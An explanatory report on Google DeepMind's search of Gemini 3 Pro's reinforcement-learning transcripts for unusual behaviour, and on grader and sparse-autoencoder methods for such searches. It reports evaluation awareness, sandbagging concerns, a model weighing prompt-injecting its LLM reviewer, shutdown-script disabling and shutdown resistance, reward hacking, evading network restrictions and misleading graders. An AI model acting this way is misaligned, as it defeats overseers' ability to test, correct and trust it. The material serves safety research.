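# Searching reinforcement-learning training transcripts for unusual model behaviours

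## What did Google DeepMind search for in Gemini 3 Pro's training transcripts, and what did it find?

In late 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which tries to explain what neural networks do from their internal workings, reported that it had searched transcripts from the reinforcement-learning (RL) training of Gemini 3 Pro, one of Google's large models. The team found passages of exaggerated frustration and passages in which the model guessed that it was being tested. During RL, a language model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure grades the attempts, and the developer changes the model to make higher-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. If the developer keeps the text of these attempts, it has a very large record of how the model behaved while it was learning.

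### How training produces transcripts

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. It gets most of its knowledge and its habit of writing like a person from this stage. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the model to reproduce example responses. SFT and reinforcement learning (RL) are both part of "post-training". Google described the post-training data for the previous generation, Gemini 2.5 Pro, as paired instructions and responses, human preference data, and data on the use of tools, which are outside programs that the model can call.

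Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model by scoring its attempts at tasks, rather than giving it examples to copy. Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. Each attempt's score, called the reward, is the share of ten hidden tests that the function passes. The model generates text partly at random, so four attempts at the same task come out differently.

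| Attempt | What the model wrote | Reward | Reward minus average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Sorts the list, handles odd and even lengths | 1.0 | +0.3 |
| B | Sorts the list, forgets even lengths | 0.6 | −0.1 |
| C | Forgets to sort | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| D | Complains that the task is absurd, then writes the same code as A | 1.0 | +0.3 |

In one common form of RL, the training procedure compares each reward with the group's average, here 0.7. It then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the text of A and D slightly more probable and the text of B and C slightly less. Over many such tasks, the model learns to sort its lists routinely. The complaint in D becomes more probable along with the code because the reward applies to the whole attempt. It is harder to tell whether anyone can detect such an effect in real transcripts.

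A transcript, or rollout, is the full text of one attempt: the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before its answer), any tool calls with their results, and the answer. People can read only a sample of the transcripts from a large training run, so an LLM grader, also called an autorater, reads most of them. The grader is a language model instructed to report or score what a transcript contains, for example whether the model being trained remarks that somebody is testing it.

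### The goals of the search

Google DeepMind described the search in two posts published together around 1 December 2025. One of them, an agenda of research directions, covers the search in a single sentence under the heading "Discovering Unusual Behaviours". The team wrote that running LLM graders on Gemini 3 Pro's RL transcripts had been fruitful and had uncovered "unusual model emotion, eval awareness, and other things", but did not name the other things. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, or stated belief, that it is being tested. The team said it looks for unusual behaviours because they are evidence for or against a model's alignment and provide material for further research. Elsewhere in the agenda, the team calls this work "data trawling", classes it as method development, and names the logs of working AI agents as another place to apply it.

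The companion post, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, describes the search more fully and uses it to illustrate how the team thinks research should be done. The team defines a "North Star" as an intermediate goal that would help the arrival of artificial general intelligence go well. This goal usually concerns future models, which nobody can study yet, so researchers also need a proxy task, an objective task on today's models that stands in for the goal. The team considers a proxy good if success on it would persuade you that you had come closer to the North Star.

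The team had two tentative North Stars for its work on the transcripts. One was to discover weird behaviours in future models so that developers can mitigate or fix them, and its proxy task was to find weird behaviours in Gemini 3 Pro. This pairing passes the team's test fairly easily, because a way of reading transcripts that reveals unexpected behaviour in one model could plausibly work on the next.

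The other North Star was to learn whether RL training causes evaluation awareness in general. Its proxy task was to look for evidence of evaluation awareness in RL training. This proxy matches its goal less closely, because a model could start RL already inclined to suspect tests, and its transcripts would then contain such suspicions even if RL had not caused them. The team called this task "more of a stepping stone than a full proxy" and said the next question was whether the behaviour earns reward and why.

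A later experiment by the same Google DeepMind team bears on that question, though it used different models. The team applied SFT to versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pretrained, then compared them with the production versions. The two sets scored similarly on the team's safety tests, one of which measured evaluation awareness. RL therefore does not appear to be the main source of the behaviours those tests measured in these models. The team had expected a different result, and it warned against extending this one to other model families.

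The researchers also write in the companion post that their search was "much less productive" before they had a North Star in mind. This is their impression, and they give no before-and-after comparison. They also report a contrary experience from Jack Lindsey, who leads an interpretability group at the AI developer Anthropic. He told them that he finds objective tasks useful for validating a result at the end but not particularly helpful along the way. His group also has access to proprietary RL transcripts, and the DeepMind team thinks such access justifies a less directed search, because researchers who are among the first to look at something are likely to find something.

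### What the team found

The most detailed description of the findings is in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025), which records whether the model had reached any capability level that could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The passage on training is in an appendix at the end of the report, which covers evaluation awareness and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance by a model that realises it is being tested). The report's misalignment section instead covers whether the model is capable of evading oversight (it solved one of four stealth challenges) and of working out and exploiting the details of its own situation (three of eleven challenges).

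Google DeepMind says it "briefly investigated" outputs from Gemini 3 Pro's post-training for signs of evaluation awareness. Researchers read some outputs by hand and used two autoraters, one to detect anomalies and one to detect evaluation awareness. The team reports anomalous behaviour in the chain of thought and "potential examples" of evaluation awareness. It describes the exercise as early work and a proof of concept for searching large blocks of model output.

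The team reported finding "at least one example" of evaluation awareness. In the transcript it printed, the model strongly suspects that the purpose of a long conversation is to "verify if I remember that very first instruction". The companion post describes evaluation awareness as "non-zero", which a single transcript would be enough to support. A long exchange that depends on an early instruction may well be a memory test, and the model's guess is not evidence of what it would do if it thought nobody was checking. In a footnote to the companion post, the team calls minor the remarks older models made when they noticed a "needle in a haystack" test, in which a developer hides one fact in a long text and asks for it back. The printed example looks closer to those remarks than to the case that worried the field in 2025, when Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared perfectly aligned on a set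 of tests largely because it recognised them as tests.

Google DeepMind also writes that Gemini 3 Pro expressed frustration in "various overly emotional ways" in situations that "seemed contradictory or impossible". According to the safety report, the chain of thought from a single rollout contains both the sentence "My trust in reality is fading" and an emoticon of a figure flipping a table, "(╯°□°)╯︵ ┻━┻", though later accounts tend to list these as two finds. The published evidence from training therefore consists of three quotations from what appear to be two transcripts. "Frustration" here describes only the language, and Google DeepMind does not claim that the model felt anything.

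The team adds that the outbursts sometimes accompanied the thought that the environment might be unrealistic, so the two findings overlap. A model given an impossible task has some reason to doubt that the task is real, and "My trust in reality is fading" could be an example of either finding. The team does not describe the task that provoked this line. Contradictory instructions or a faulty tool would fit what the team does say, and the transcript would then be evidence of a defect in the training environment as much as of a quirk of the model.

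The same appendix prints several more alarming passages, which come from separate capability evaluations of the model, not from the transcript search. One passage raises the possibility that a reviewer is "an LLM that I can prompt-inject", meaning one the model could manipulate by planting instructions in the text the reviewer reads. It comes from a stealth challenge, in which the evaluators had given the model a devious objective and told it to avoid raising suspicion. The team checked its evaluation transcripts for sandbagging and found none. It reports no sandbagging in training either, but is concerned that awareness of oversight at this stage might make sandbagging more likely, and plans to keep monitoring.

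### Why an interpretability team read text

Reading what a model writes is unusual work for a team that specialises in models' internals, but the team had changed course over the preceding year. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into components that a person might interpret. It concluded that they were good at finding things nobody had thought to look for, but that simpler methods often worked better when the researcher already had a specific target. This and similar experience led the team to adopt a rule it calls method minimalism, which is to try the simplest applicable methods first, such as prompting or reading the chain of thought, and to build something complicated only if they fail.

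An earlier investigation of Gemini 2.5 Pro had shown how useful this rule could be. The model was solving maths problems in a computer terminal, and its instructions said it would be shut down before it could finish. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the instructions asked it to allow the shutdown. Self-preservation was one possible explanation, but after reading the chain of thought, the researchers suspected that the model was confused about whether to finish the problems or permit the shutdown, since it could not do both. They tested this without examining the model's internals, by changing the prompt to state that shutdown took absolute precedence, and the model then complied every time. However, Google DeepMind notes that the research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted shutdown under the clarified instruction,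 so the explanation may not apply to other developers' models.

Starting from the model's internals is also technically difficult. In Google DeepMind's agenda post, the team estimates that a model with about 50 layers can carry out roughly 100 serial steps of computation to produce one token (a word or part of a word), and about 100,000 over a 1,000-token chain of thought. Most interpretability tools examine how a model produces a single token. The team says it does not yet know how to apply them satisfactorily to a long chain of reasoning, whereas the text is at least a readable trace of the whole chain.

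How useful a reasoning trace is depends partly on how training affected it. RL on Gemini 3 Pro penalised long thoughts, but with minor exceptions Google DeepMind computed the other rewards without reference to the thoughts. It argues that training therefore put little pressure on the model to hide its real reasoning behind reassuring thoughts. This helps a search for unusual behaviour, because rewarding calm, agreeable thoughts might have removed the table-flipping without removing its cause. The company's graders also rated 99.98% of transcripts comprehensible and 99.85% informative about the model's output, but thoughts that appear readable and relevant can still leave something out.

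The other rule that shaped the work limits open-ended exploration. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the team's leader, Nanda (2025), gave the Gemini 3 transcripts as an example of following one's curiosity in a promising place, and reported "a lot of weird stuff in there". The team aims to stop exploring after two weeks and look for an objective task that would validate what it has found. If there is none, the researchers try another approach or another project. They can extend the exploration, but the extension needs its own deadline, and the team advises granting only one. The team acknowledges that the limit may cut off undirected work that would have led to a rare large discovery, and its members disagree about how much of such work to do. Nobody has said how long the transcript search lasted.

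### What the team has not disclosed

The safety report, the two posts and the talk do not give the number of transcripts the team had or the number its graders read. Nanda spoke of "looking at all of the RL training transcripts from Gemini 3", but this was an aside in a talk and, taken literally, is hard to reconcile with a brief investigation, so it is weak evidence of the sample size. The safety report refers to outputs "from post-training" and the posts to RL transcripts, so it is also unclear exactly which outputs the search covered. Google DeepMind has not described the tasks in the sample or how it chose them.

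Google DeepMind also has not published the graders' instructions, the name of the model that did the grading, or what the anomaly detector counted as an anomaly. It does not say what share of all transcripts contained each behaviour, so readers cannot tell whether a reported behaviour occurred in one transcript in a hundred or one in a million.

The graders' false-positive and false-negative rates are unknown. The nearest indication comes from the later SFT study, where Google DeepMind ran autoraters over the model's thoughts and responses to 50,000 anonymised user prompts and cautioned that many of the positives were probably false. Those were different graders on different data, but the warning is a reason to distrust any count of flagged transcripts that nobody has checked by hand.

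Finally, the team has not said what reward the frustrated or suspicious attempts received, whether such attempts became more common as training went on, or whether anyone changed the training as a result. More recent publications do not answer these questions either. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) reviews two years of the laboratory's safety research and describes the interpretability team's investigations of suspicious behaviour and its tools for comparing models, but it does not discuss the Gemini 3 Pro transcripts.

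## How can LLM graders find behaviours that nobody has named in advance?

An LLM grader can find an unnamed behaviour by comparing transcripts and describing how they differ. Once the difference has a name, a grader can look for it in other transcripts. Google DeepMind has not published how its two autoraters worked, so the closest published procedures come from other projects, including some whose papers Nanda co-wrote.

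### Targeted and open searches

In a targeted search, the researcher already has a behaviour in mind, and the grader reports whether each transcript contains it. The instruction might read as follows (this is an invented example):

> Does the model state or imply that somebody is testing it? Answer yes or no, and quote the sentence that supports a "yes". Ignore tasks that are about testing, such as writing unit tests.

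In an open search, the grader has to come up with the behaviour. This instruction is also invented:

> Here is one attempt from training, followed by ten attempts at the same task by an earlier version of the model. List up to three things that happen only in the first attempt. Describe each precisely enough for another reader to recognise it elsewhere, and quote an example. If nothing stands out, write "none".

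A targeted search applies the same question to every transcript, so it produces counts, but it misses whatever the question leaves out. A search using the first instruction above would miss an emoticon flipping a table, or a change in behaviour that the model never puts into words. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, found such a change when they told Gemini 2.5 Flash, in its system prompt, that it was being evaluated. On 2,000 programming problems, the model laid out its thinking in a structured way 19 percentage points more often than without the prompt, a difference that a search for remarks about tests would not detect.

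An open search can find behaviours that nobody has named in advance, but it has weaknesses. A habit does not stand out if all ten comparison attempts share it. Graders also describe the same behaviour in different words ("exasperated" in one transcript, "gives up theatrically" in the next), so their answers can't simply be added up. A grader's idea of what is odd also comes from its own training, so a grader from the same family as the model may well treat the family's quirks as normal.

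### Proposing, merging and scoring

LLM graders can start with an open-ended search, and the results can then be turned into targeted questions. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) describe such a procedure in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They had trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on programming problems, and in many runs it learned reward hacking, or getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. They wanted to know what distinguished the text of the reward-hacking attempts.

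An LLM agent first works through the training runs one at a time, compares them with a set of control transcripts, and adds anything distinctive to a master list. Each entry has a name, a description, guidance for scoring, and the identifiers of the transcripts that prompted it, so that a person can check them. The agent can list any kind of behaviour, but it sees only attempts from within 40 training steps of the point where reward hacking took hold.

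The agent then removes duplicates from the list and proposes further merges, rewordings and deletions until the list is below a set length. The several dozen attributes that remain replace the open question "what is different here?" with specific questions. Another model, DeepSeek v4 Flash, then scores a sample of transcripts on every attribute.

The agent's list still needed human editing. Wong and colleagues read through its 80 attributes and removed eight. They added two measures they had noticed themselves, the share of a response that is prose and the share of its code that is comments. They do not claim that the list is exhaustive. They also corrected for the number of attributes they tested, since with 70 tests at the usual 5% threshold, three or four would pass by luck.

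One entry shows why the control transcripts matter. The model wrote a complete program but left off the mark that closes a block of code in 82% of the hacking attempts from runs where an LLM grader penalised hacking, and in 85% of attempts from runs where the loophole did not exist. The omission is just how this model writes, but a reader who had seen only the hacking attempts might have called it a symptom of hacking. By contrast, the model labelled its test calls "Example 1", "Example 2" and so on inside the test function in 11% of the same hacking attempts and 0.0% of the controls.

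What counts as unusual therefore depends on what the transcripts are compared with. Comparing them with attempts by an earlier version of the same model shows what changed during training, while comparing them with attempts by another company's model shows what is peculiar to the model family. Both comparisons should use matching tasks. If the transcripts that show frustration mostly come from impossible tasks and the comparison transcripts from easy ones, the search will mainly find differences between the tasks.

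### Rare behaviours and false alarms

Even a good grader produces mostly false alarms when the behaviour is rare. Suppose, for illustration, that a million transcripts contain 100 true cases, and that the grader catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It flags 90 true cases and 9,999 others, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is real, even though the grader classifies about 99% of transcripts correctly. For half of its flags to be real, it could wrongly flag only about one in 11,000 ordinary transcripts.

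A second grader can help by rereading the flagged transcripts. If it has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first grader's, it keeps 81 of the 90 true cases and about 100 of the 9,999 false alarms. That leaves about 181 transcripts, few enough for a person to read.

Independence is a strong assumption, because it requires that a transcript that misled the first grader be no more likely than any other to mislead the second. Two language models with similar instructions will often misread the same passage, such as one where a user asks the model to pretend it is taking an exam. If a tenth of the first grader's false alarms are of this kind and the second grader repeats all of them, a tenth of the false alarms will remain even if the second grader makes no other mistakes.

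| Search | Transcripts flagged | True cases among them | Share that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One grader | about 10,090 | 90 | 0.9% |
| Two graders, independent errors | about 181 | 81 | 45% |
| Two graders, a tenth of false alarms shared | about 1,171 | 81 | 7% |
| Two graders, all errors shared | about 10,090 | 90 | 0.9% |

If two graders share even a tenth of their false alarms, most of the benefit of adding the second is lost. If they share all their errors, the second grader removes no false alarms, and their perfect agreement looks like confirmation. Wong and colleagues found that a model in training can learn to write in ways that mislead an LLM grader, which is another reason to expect shared errors. A different kind of check is more useful than a second grader built on a similar model. If the behaviour always leaves the same text in a transcript, a keyword search is enough. Otherwise,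 a person has to read the transcripts.

Human readers can estimate the share of false alarms fairly quickly by reading a random hundred of the flagged transcripts. Misses are much harder to estimate. In the example, the first grader misses ten true cases among roughly 990,000 unflagged transcripts, so someone who reads a random thousand of those will almost certainly find none. Researchers can instead plant known examples in the collection and count how many the grader flags, but this only measures how well it finds behaviours similar to the planted ones.

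Sampling before the search saves money but can miss rare cases. A random sample of 10,000 from the million transcripts would contain one true case on average, and about 37% of samples would contain none. It may be better to sample heavily from the tasks or stages of training where the behaviour seems likely, as Wong and colleagues did. The resulting count describes only that part of training, so it doesn't give the base rate, which is the share of all transcripts in which the behaviour occurs.

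### Candidate features from sparse autoencoders

Google DeepMind's agenda lists its grader search alongside two methods that use sparse autoencoders. A search by an LLM grader covers only the differences that the grader proposes. A sparse autoencoder supplies tens of thousands of features in advance, software counts each one, and the researcher then looks at the counts that differ.

Jiang and colleagues pass each text through a "reader" model, which need not be the model that wrote it. At each token, the reader's internal state is a list of numbers, x. An autoencoder converts x into a much longer list, a = σ(Wx + b), and a second set of weights rebuilds x from a. The autoencoder learns W and b, and σ is a simple function applied to each entry. A penalty during training keeps most entries of a at zero, so each entry tends to respond to one recognisable thing, such as mentions of dogs. An LLM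 names the entry after comparing ten phrases that activate it with ten that do not. For each text, the method records the highest value that each entry reaches at any token.

Jiang and colleagues looked for behaviours peculiar to xAI's Grok-4 by comparing its responses to 1,000 chat prompts with those of nine other leading models. They ranked features by how much more often each appeared in Grok-4's responses. An LLM condensed the top 200 into at most ten hypotheses, and an LLM judge checked every hypothesis against every response. Grok-4 clarified ambiguities 20 percentage points more often than the other models and invited further interaction 46 points more often. When a riddle about eggs in a carton ended by asking how many had left "the basket", Grok-4 pointed out the mismatch and offered several readings. The agenda describes Grok-4 as unusually cautious, which is a slightly broader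 claim than the measurements support.

The same paper compares the autoencoder method with LLMs working alone. An LLM read pairs of responses to the same prompt and proposed differences, which were then summarised or clustered. This used two to eight times as many tokens as the autoencoder method, and the differences were smaller on average once the judge had checked them. The LLM's proposals were also broader, such as "flawed reasoning", while the autoencoder's were closer to "asking clarifying question". In a separate test, Jiang and colleagues planted ten texts with odd combinations, such as Croatian with a lot of emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. The autoencoder method recovered the combinations. The LLM found them in some orderings of the data but missed them in others, so a single open search may be unreliable.

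The autoencoder method can count only the features that the autoencoder learned, and it still relies on an LLM judge for the final check, which can make mistakes. All the texts in these experiments were shorter than 2,048 tokens, whereas a transcript of a long task can run to tens of thousands.

The agenda's other example, HypotheSAEs, starts with labelled texts, such as headlines paired with the number of people who clicked on them. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) convert each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and train a small autoencoder on the embeddings. A regression selects the features that best predict the label, and an LLM then names them. With transcripts, the label could be the stage of training or which model, old or new, wrote the text.

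Naming the features last is safe only if the names describe them accurately. Movva and colleagues measure a feature's predictive value by its separation score, the gap between the average label of texts that have the feature and that of texts that lack it. If those averages are 0.7 and 0.4, the score is 0.3. They prove that, for labels between 0 and 1, the name's score is at least the feature's score minus a penalty, δ, which grows as the texts that match the name differ more from the texts that have the feature. If δ is 0.1, the name's score in this example is at least 0.2.

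In tests on headlines, restaurant reviews and speeches in the US Congress, 45 of the 60 hypotheses from HypotheSAEs held up on texts that had not been used to generate them. For three rival methods, the counts were 24, 23 and 20. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* reports that HypotheSAEs cost $1.29 and took 18 minutes on the speeches. The two rivals that rely most on LLMs cost $11.02 and $69.92 and took between nine and sixteen hours, even though they used only 20,000 of the 114,000 training speeches. These two use an LLM to check each candidate hypothesis against each text, while HypotheSAEs selects its features before an LLM reads anything. The figures show that HypotheSAEs is cheap and productive, but not how it compares with Google DeepMind's approach, because none of the rivals was an LLM grader with an open instruction.

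Because the selection step is ordinary statistics, it can also handle mismatched tasks. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) extends HypotheSAEs so that the researcher can control for other variables when selecting features. For RL transcripts, the obvious variable would be the type of task. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position* that sparse autoencoders may be less effective for acting on known concepts but are especially powerful for discovering unknown ones. Some of them invented HypotheSAEs, so they are not neutral, but Google DeepMind's team had already reached a similar view after sparse autoencoders disappointed it in its own work.

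### Searches of other models' training transcripts

*Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested both approaches on RL transcripts. The model was learning Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate and sometimes betray one another. Two training runs produced 6,400 games, and the main analysis used 900 from the run that went well. Each game was about 50,000 tokens long, so the LLM method used one model to summarise each game in about 10,000 tokens and then summarise those summaries in batches. A stronger model then proposed hypotheses about how play had changed. The autoencoder method identified features that became more or less common during training, and an LLM then grouped related features.

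To test each hypothesis, Yan and colleagues showed LLM judges two 250-token excerpts, one from early in training and one from late, and asked which was earlier, both with and without the hypothesis. The judges' accuracy improved significantly with the hypotheses from 26 of 29 grouped features, 9 of 20 single features and 3 of 14 proposals from the LLM summaries. This test favours the autoencoder, because 250 tokens are too few to show a plan that unfolds over a whole game. Three experts who rated the hypotheses without knowing their source found the LLM's the most helpful (0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.85 for grouped features and 0.63 for single ones). Results were mixed when human volunteers took the early-or-late test. One grouped feature, about dividing the map into spheres of influence, raised their accuracy by 52 percentage points, and another, about switching languages, lowered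 it by 28.

Without a hypothesis, the three LLM judges agreed hardly more than chance (0.04 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). With one, agreement rose to 0.61, and when all three agreed they were right 97% of the time. Yan and colleagues could check this because they knew which excerpt came first. In a search for odd behaviour, nobody knows the right answers in advance, so graders that agree because they share an instruction may all be making the same mistake.

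The summaries revealed alliances against Germany and a fall in tool errors, while the autoencoder features revealed the model posing as Napoleon, issuing ultimatums and correcting itself in mid-thought. Most of the latter were missing from the summaries, even though the summariser's instructions stressed anomalous behaviour. A summary is likely to omit a single outburst in 50,000 tokens. While reading transcripts to follow up a feature for repeated messages, the researchers noticed that the model had also begun to write repeated diary entries, which neither method had reported. Keyword matching confirmed both habits.

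*Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) applies a much smaller autoencoder, modelled on HypotheSAEs, to responses from RL training. It has 32 features, and GPT-5 names each one from the 15 responses that activate it most strongly. These features can describe broad differences in style, but with only 32 of them, a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 transcripts is unlikely to get its own feature.

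Anthropic reports on its training transcripts in system cards, the documents it publishes with new models. The card for Claude Opus 4 (2025) has a section called "Reinforcement learning behavior review", and the cards for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 each have one called "Training data review". The card for Claude Mythos Preview also covers "apparent affect" during training, which is close to what Google DeepMind calls unusual emotion.

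*Reward Hacking*, an online summary of the Mythos Preview card, gives figures of a kind that Google DeepMind has not published. Anthropic reviewed several hundred thousand training transcripts with tools that summarise transcripts and then summarise the summaries. In about 0.05% of training episodes, the model tried to get around network restrictions to download data that would let it shortcut its task, and in about 0.01% it succeeded. The lower rate equals the 100 in a million of the invented example. Even at the higher rate, more than 95% of the flags from a grader with the error rates assumed in that example would be false. Ordinary software can check for attempts to reach the internet, because they leave tool calls and results in the transcript, but somebody has to read a passage to judge whether it shows frustration or a suspicion of being tested.

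## Do RL transcripts show which behaviours training reinforced?

RL transcripts contain every attempt that training could reward, but they do not by themselves show which behaviours the rewards reinforced. In its agenda, Google DeepMind says it is interested in the transcripts because "any behaviour reinforced in the final model was likely present in some RL transcripts", unless the behaviour came from an earlier stage of training.

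If RL taught a finished model to insult its users, some training transcript probably contains an insult. But finding an insult in a transcript does not show that RL reinforced insults, because a model in training also does many things that training then discourages. A model may also have picked up a habit before RL, as may be the case with evaluation awareness.

### From sampling to reinforcement

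The argument is sound as far as direct effects go. RL scores attempts that the model has actually made, so it cannot directly reward a kind of attempt that the model never makes. For a behaviour that an attempt either contains or lacks, a simplified rule gives the direction and speed of the change:

dp/dt = p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₀)

For a given task, p is the probability that an attempt contains the behaviour, r₁ is the mean reward of attempts that contain it, and r₀ is the mean reward of attempts that do not.

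The rule is the two-option case of the replicator equation from evolutionary game theory. In that equation, each option's probability grows at a rate equal to that probability times the amount by which the option's reward exceeds the average. With two options, the average reward is pr₁ + (1 − p)r₀, so the behaviour's reward exceeds it by (1 − p)(r₁ − r₀), and multiplying by p gives the rule. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) connects the equation to policy-gradient methods, which developers commonly use to train language models with RL. The connection holds for a "tabular" policy, which stores a separate number for each option. A language model computes all its probabilities from shared weights, so the rule is only a rough guide to real training.

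In the earlier example of the median function, one attempt in four complained. It scored 1.0 and the other three averaged 0.6, so the rule gives 0.25 × 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.075, and the complaint becomes more common. This happens even though an attempt with the same code and no complaint scored just as well, because the other two attempts without a complaint were faulty programs that lowered the average. Once the model stops writing faulty programs, attempts with and without the complaint score the same on average, and training stops making the complaint more common.

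The factor p(1 − p) is largest when half the attempts contain the behaviour and tiny when very few do. A behaviour that occurs in one attempt in 10,000 therefore spreads very slowly at first, even if it doubles the reward.

Gemini 3 Pro's frustration appeared in situations that seemed contradictory or impossible. If a task is impossible and every attempt scores zero, frustrated and calm attempts score the same (r₁ = r₀), so the task doesn't reinforce frustration, however often it appears. The penalty on long thoughts might have slightly discouraged the outbursts if they made the thoughts longer. But tasks that were merely hard could still have reinforced frustration if frustrated attempts succeeded more often than calm ones. Determining which of these happened would require the rewards, which Google DeepMind has not published.

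### Easy and hard tasks

Anyone who has the rewards still has to compare attempts at the same task. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at an easy task and 100 at a hard one, and some attempts contain a remark about being tested.

| Task | Successes with the remark | Successes without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9 of 10 (90%) | 72 of 90 (80%) | +10 points |
| Hard | 10 of 50 (20%) | 5 of 50 (10%) | +10 points |
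| Both pooled | 19 of 60 (32%) | 77 of 140 (55%) | −23 points |

On both tasks, attempts containing the remark succeed more often, so by the rule the remark becomes more common on both. In the pooled figures, however, training appears to discourage it. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, arises here because most of the remarks occur on the hard task, where most attempts fail anyway. In real transcripts, frustration and suspicion probably cluster on hard or broken tasks too, so a pooled comparison would tend to make them look less rewarded than they were.

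Comparing rewards within one task can still mislead, because it treats an attempt as a single choice, whereas a language model chooses each token in turn. Suppose that the model curses only after it has finished writing correct code. Attempts with a curse then score better than the rest, but the curse itself doesn't affect the reward, so over many samples the updates should make cursing neither more nor less likely. A researcher could check this by cutting transcripts just before the curse, letting the model continue each one many times, and comparing the rewards of continuations with and without a curse. Google DeepMind's agenda describes a similar method for chains of thought, in which researchers resample 100 times from the start of a sentence and 100 times from its end to see whether the chance of a correct answer changes.

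### Behaviours that earn the same reward

Many unusual behaviours probably don't affect the reward. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (July 2026), from the AI safety organisation Geodesic, gives the example of a coding task that a model can complete either happily or in distress for the same reward. Its toy model has three options, two with equal reward and one with less. The updates follow the plain policy gradient, which pushes each option in proportion to its probability times the difference between its reward and the average. Because the two better options have the same reward, whichever is more common gets the bigger push and moves further ahead of the other.

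As an invented example, suppose a model initially succeeds calmly on 20% of attempts, succeeds with distress on 10% and fails on 70%. By the time failures have fallen to about 7%, calm successes have reached 80% and distressed ones 13%, so a ratio of two to one has become six to one. If the two starting shares were swapped, distressed successes would reach 80%. Somebody reading those transcripts would see distress become dominant, even though distressed successes were never rewarded more than calm ones. Under the replicator rule, the ratio would have stayed at two to one, so the result depends on details of the algorithm.

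Real training estimates its updates from limited random samples, and in Geodesic's simulations this alone led runs with the same starting point towards different habits. Geodesic had argued a week earlier, in the post *Why study alignment interventions on pre-RL checkpoints?*, that such dynamics are a reason to study the model just before heavy RL. Geodesic cautions that the toy models do not prove that language models behave this way.

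The simulations also include a case with unequal rewards. Honest attempts earn 0.8 on average, because the model can solve only 80% of the problems, while cheating always earns 1. If the model rarely cheats at the start, it first learns to solve the problems honestly and turns to cheating only with further training. Transcripts from the middle of such a run would show little cheating, which could be falsely reassuring.

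### Changes outside the training tasks

RL can also change what a model does on prompts that don't appear in its training tasks. To demonstrate this, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, used SFT to give a small model, Gemma 3 1B, two personas. Alice answers questions labelled "Distribution: A" and refuses those labelled "Distribution: B", while Bob does the reverse. The questions under the two labels are identical, and after SFT the model used each name about half the time.

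The researchers then ran RL only on questions with label A and rewarded only correct answers. The model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy on questions with label A rose from 0.40 to 0.63. Its accuracy on those with label B fell from 0.40 to zero, because Alice refuses them.

No RL transcript contained a question with label B, so nobody reading the transcripts could have seen the model refuse one. The refusals came from SFT, so they fall within Google DeepMind's exception, but RL made them universal. RL can therefore make a behaviour more common even when earlier training introduced it. A reader might have noticed the name Alice spreading through the transcripts, but would have needed to know already what Alice does elsewhere to understand why that mattered.

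Barzdukas and colleagues saw the same pattern in other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. They also saw it with personas that reasoned in different languages (English or Chinese) instead of having different names. But they constructed the personas deliberately and do not expect natural failures to resemble them closely.

*Physics of RL*, a post with another toy model, suggests how such spillover could arise without anyone planting it. In that model, when reasoning about the grader becomes more common in one training environment, it also becomes more common in similar ones. If this reasoning gives an advantage on average, it comes to dominate once the training environments are diverse enough. The author calls some of the assumptions strong and unrealistic, including that effects from different environments simply add up, and proposes testing them with experiments on small language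 models.

### What Gemini learned before RL

The exception for earlier training covers a good deal of Gemini's behaviour. The main evidence is the comparison mentioned earlier, from Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (June 2026). Gemini models with only pretraining and SFT on Gemini's own data mixture scored much like the production versions.

The tests included the published benchmark ODCV and a set of single-prompt dilemmas adapted from the auditing tool Petri. On the dilemmas, an autorater recorded how often the model made the wrong choice and how often it appeared to detect that it was being evaluated. The team also measured refusals of harmless requests that look harmful, unsafe answers to harmful requests, and several behaviours in responses to real users' prompts. In another test, the model had to speed up a program, as measured by a timing script it could not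 edit, and an autorater looked for cheating. Because the match held across the tests, the team concludes that SFT is a good stage for safety interventions on Gemini.

The team adds that future Gemini versions may differ, and commenters raised further doubts. One suggested that Google's safety RL may be ineffective, in which case the result would be weak evidence of what RL can do, and that the Petri tests might miss the properties RL affects. Others asked what counted as SFT, whether the experiment used the same data and settings as production, and how much of the effect came from pretraining alone. The experiment has no pretraining-only comparison to answer the last question. The final scores could also be similar because changes during training cancelled out, for example if training on capabilities raised evaluation awareness and later safety training lowered it.

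The evidence about frustration is more specific. Google DeepMind's follow-up, *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, lists negative emotion among the traits that SFT-only Gemini has and other models lack. The version of Gemini 3 Flash with no RL training already showed it. The team measured it by repeatedly telling the model that it was wrong, which is not the situation in the Gemini 3 Pro transcripts, and the models differ too. Even so, the flipped table may well reflect a habit that Gemini 3 Pro had before RL.

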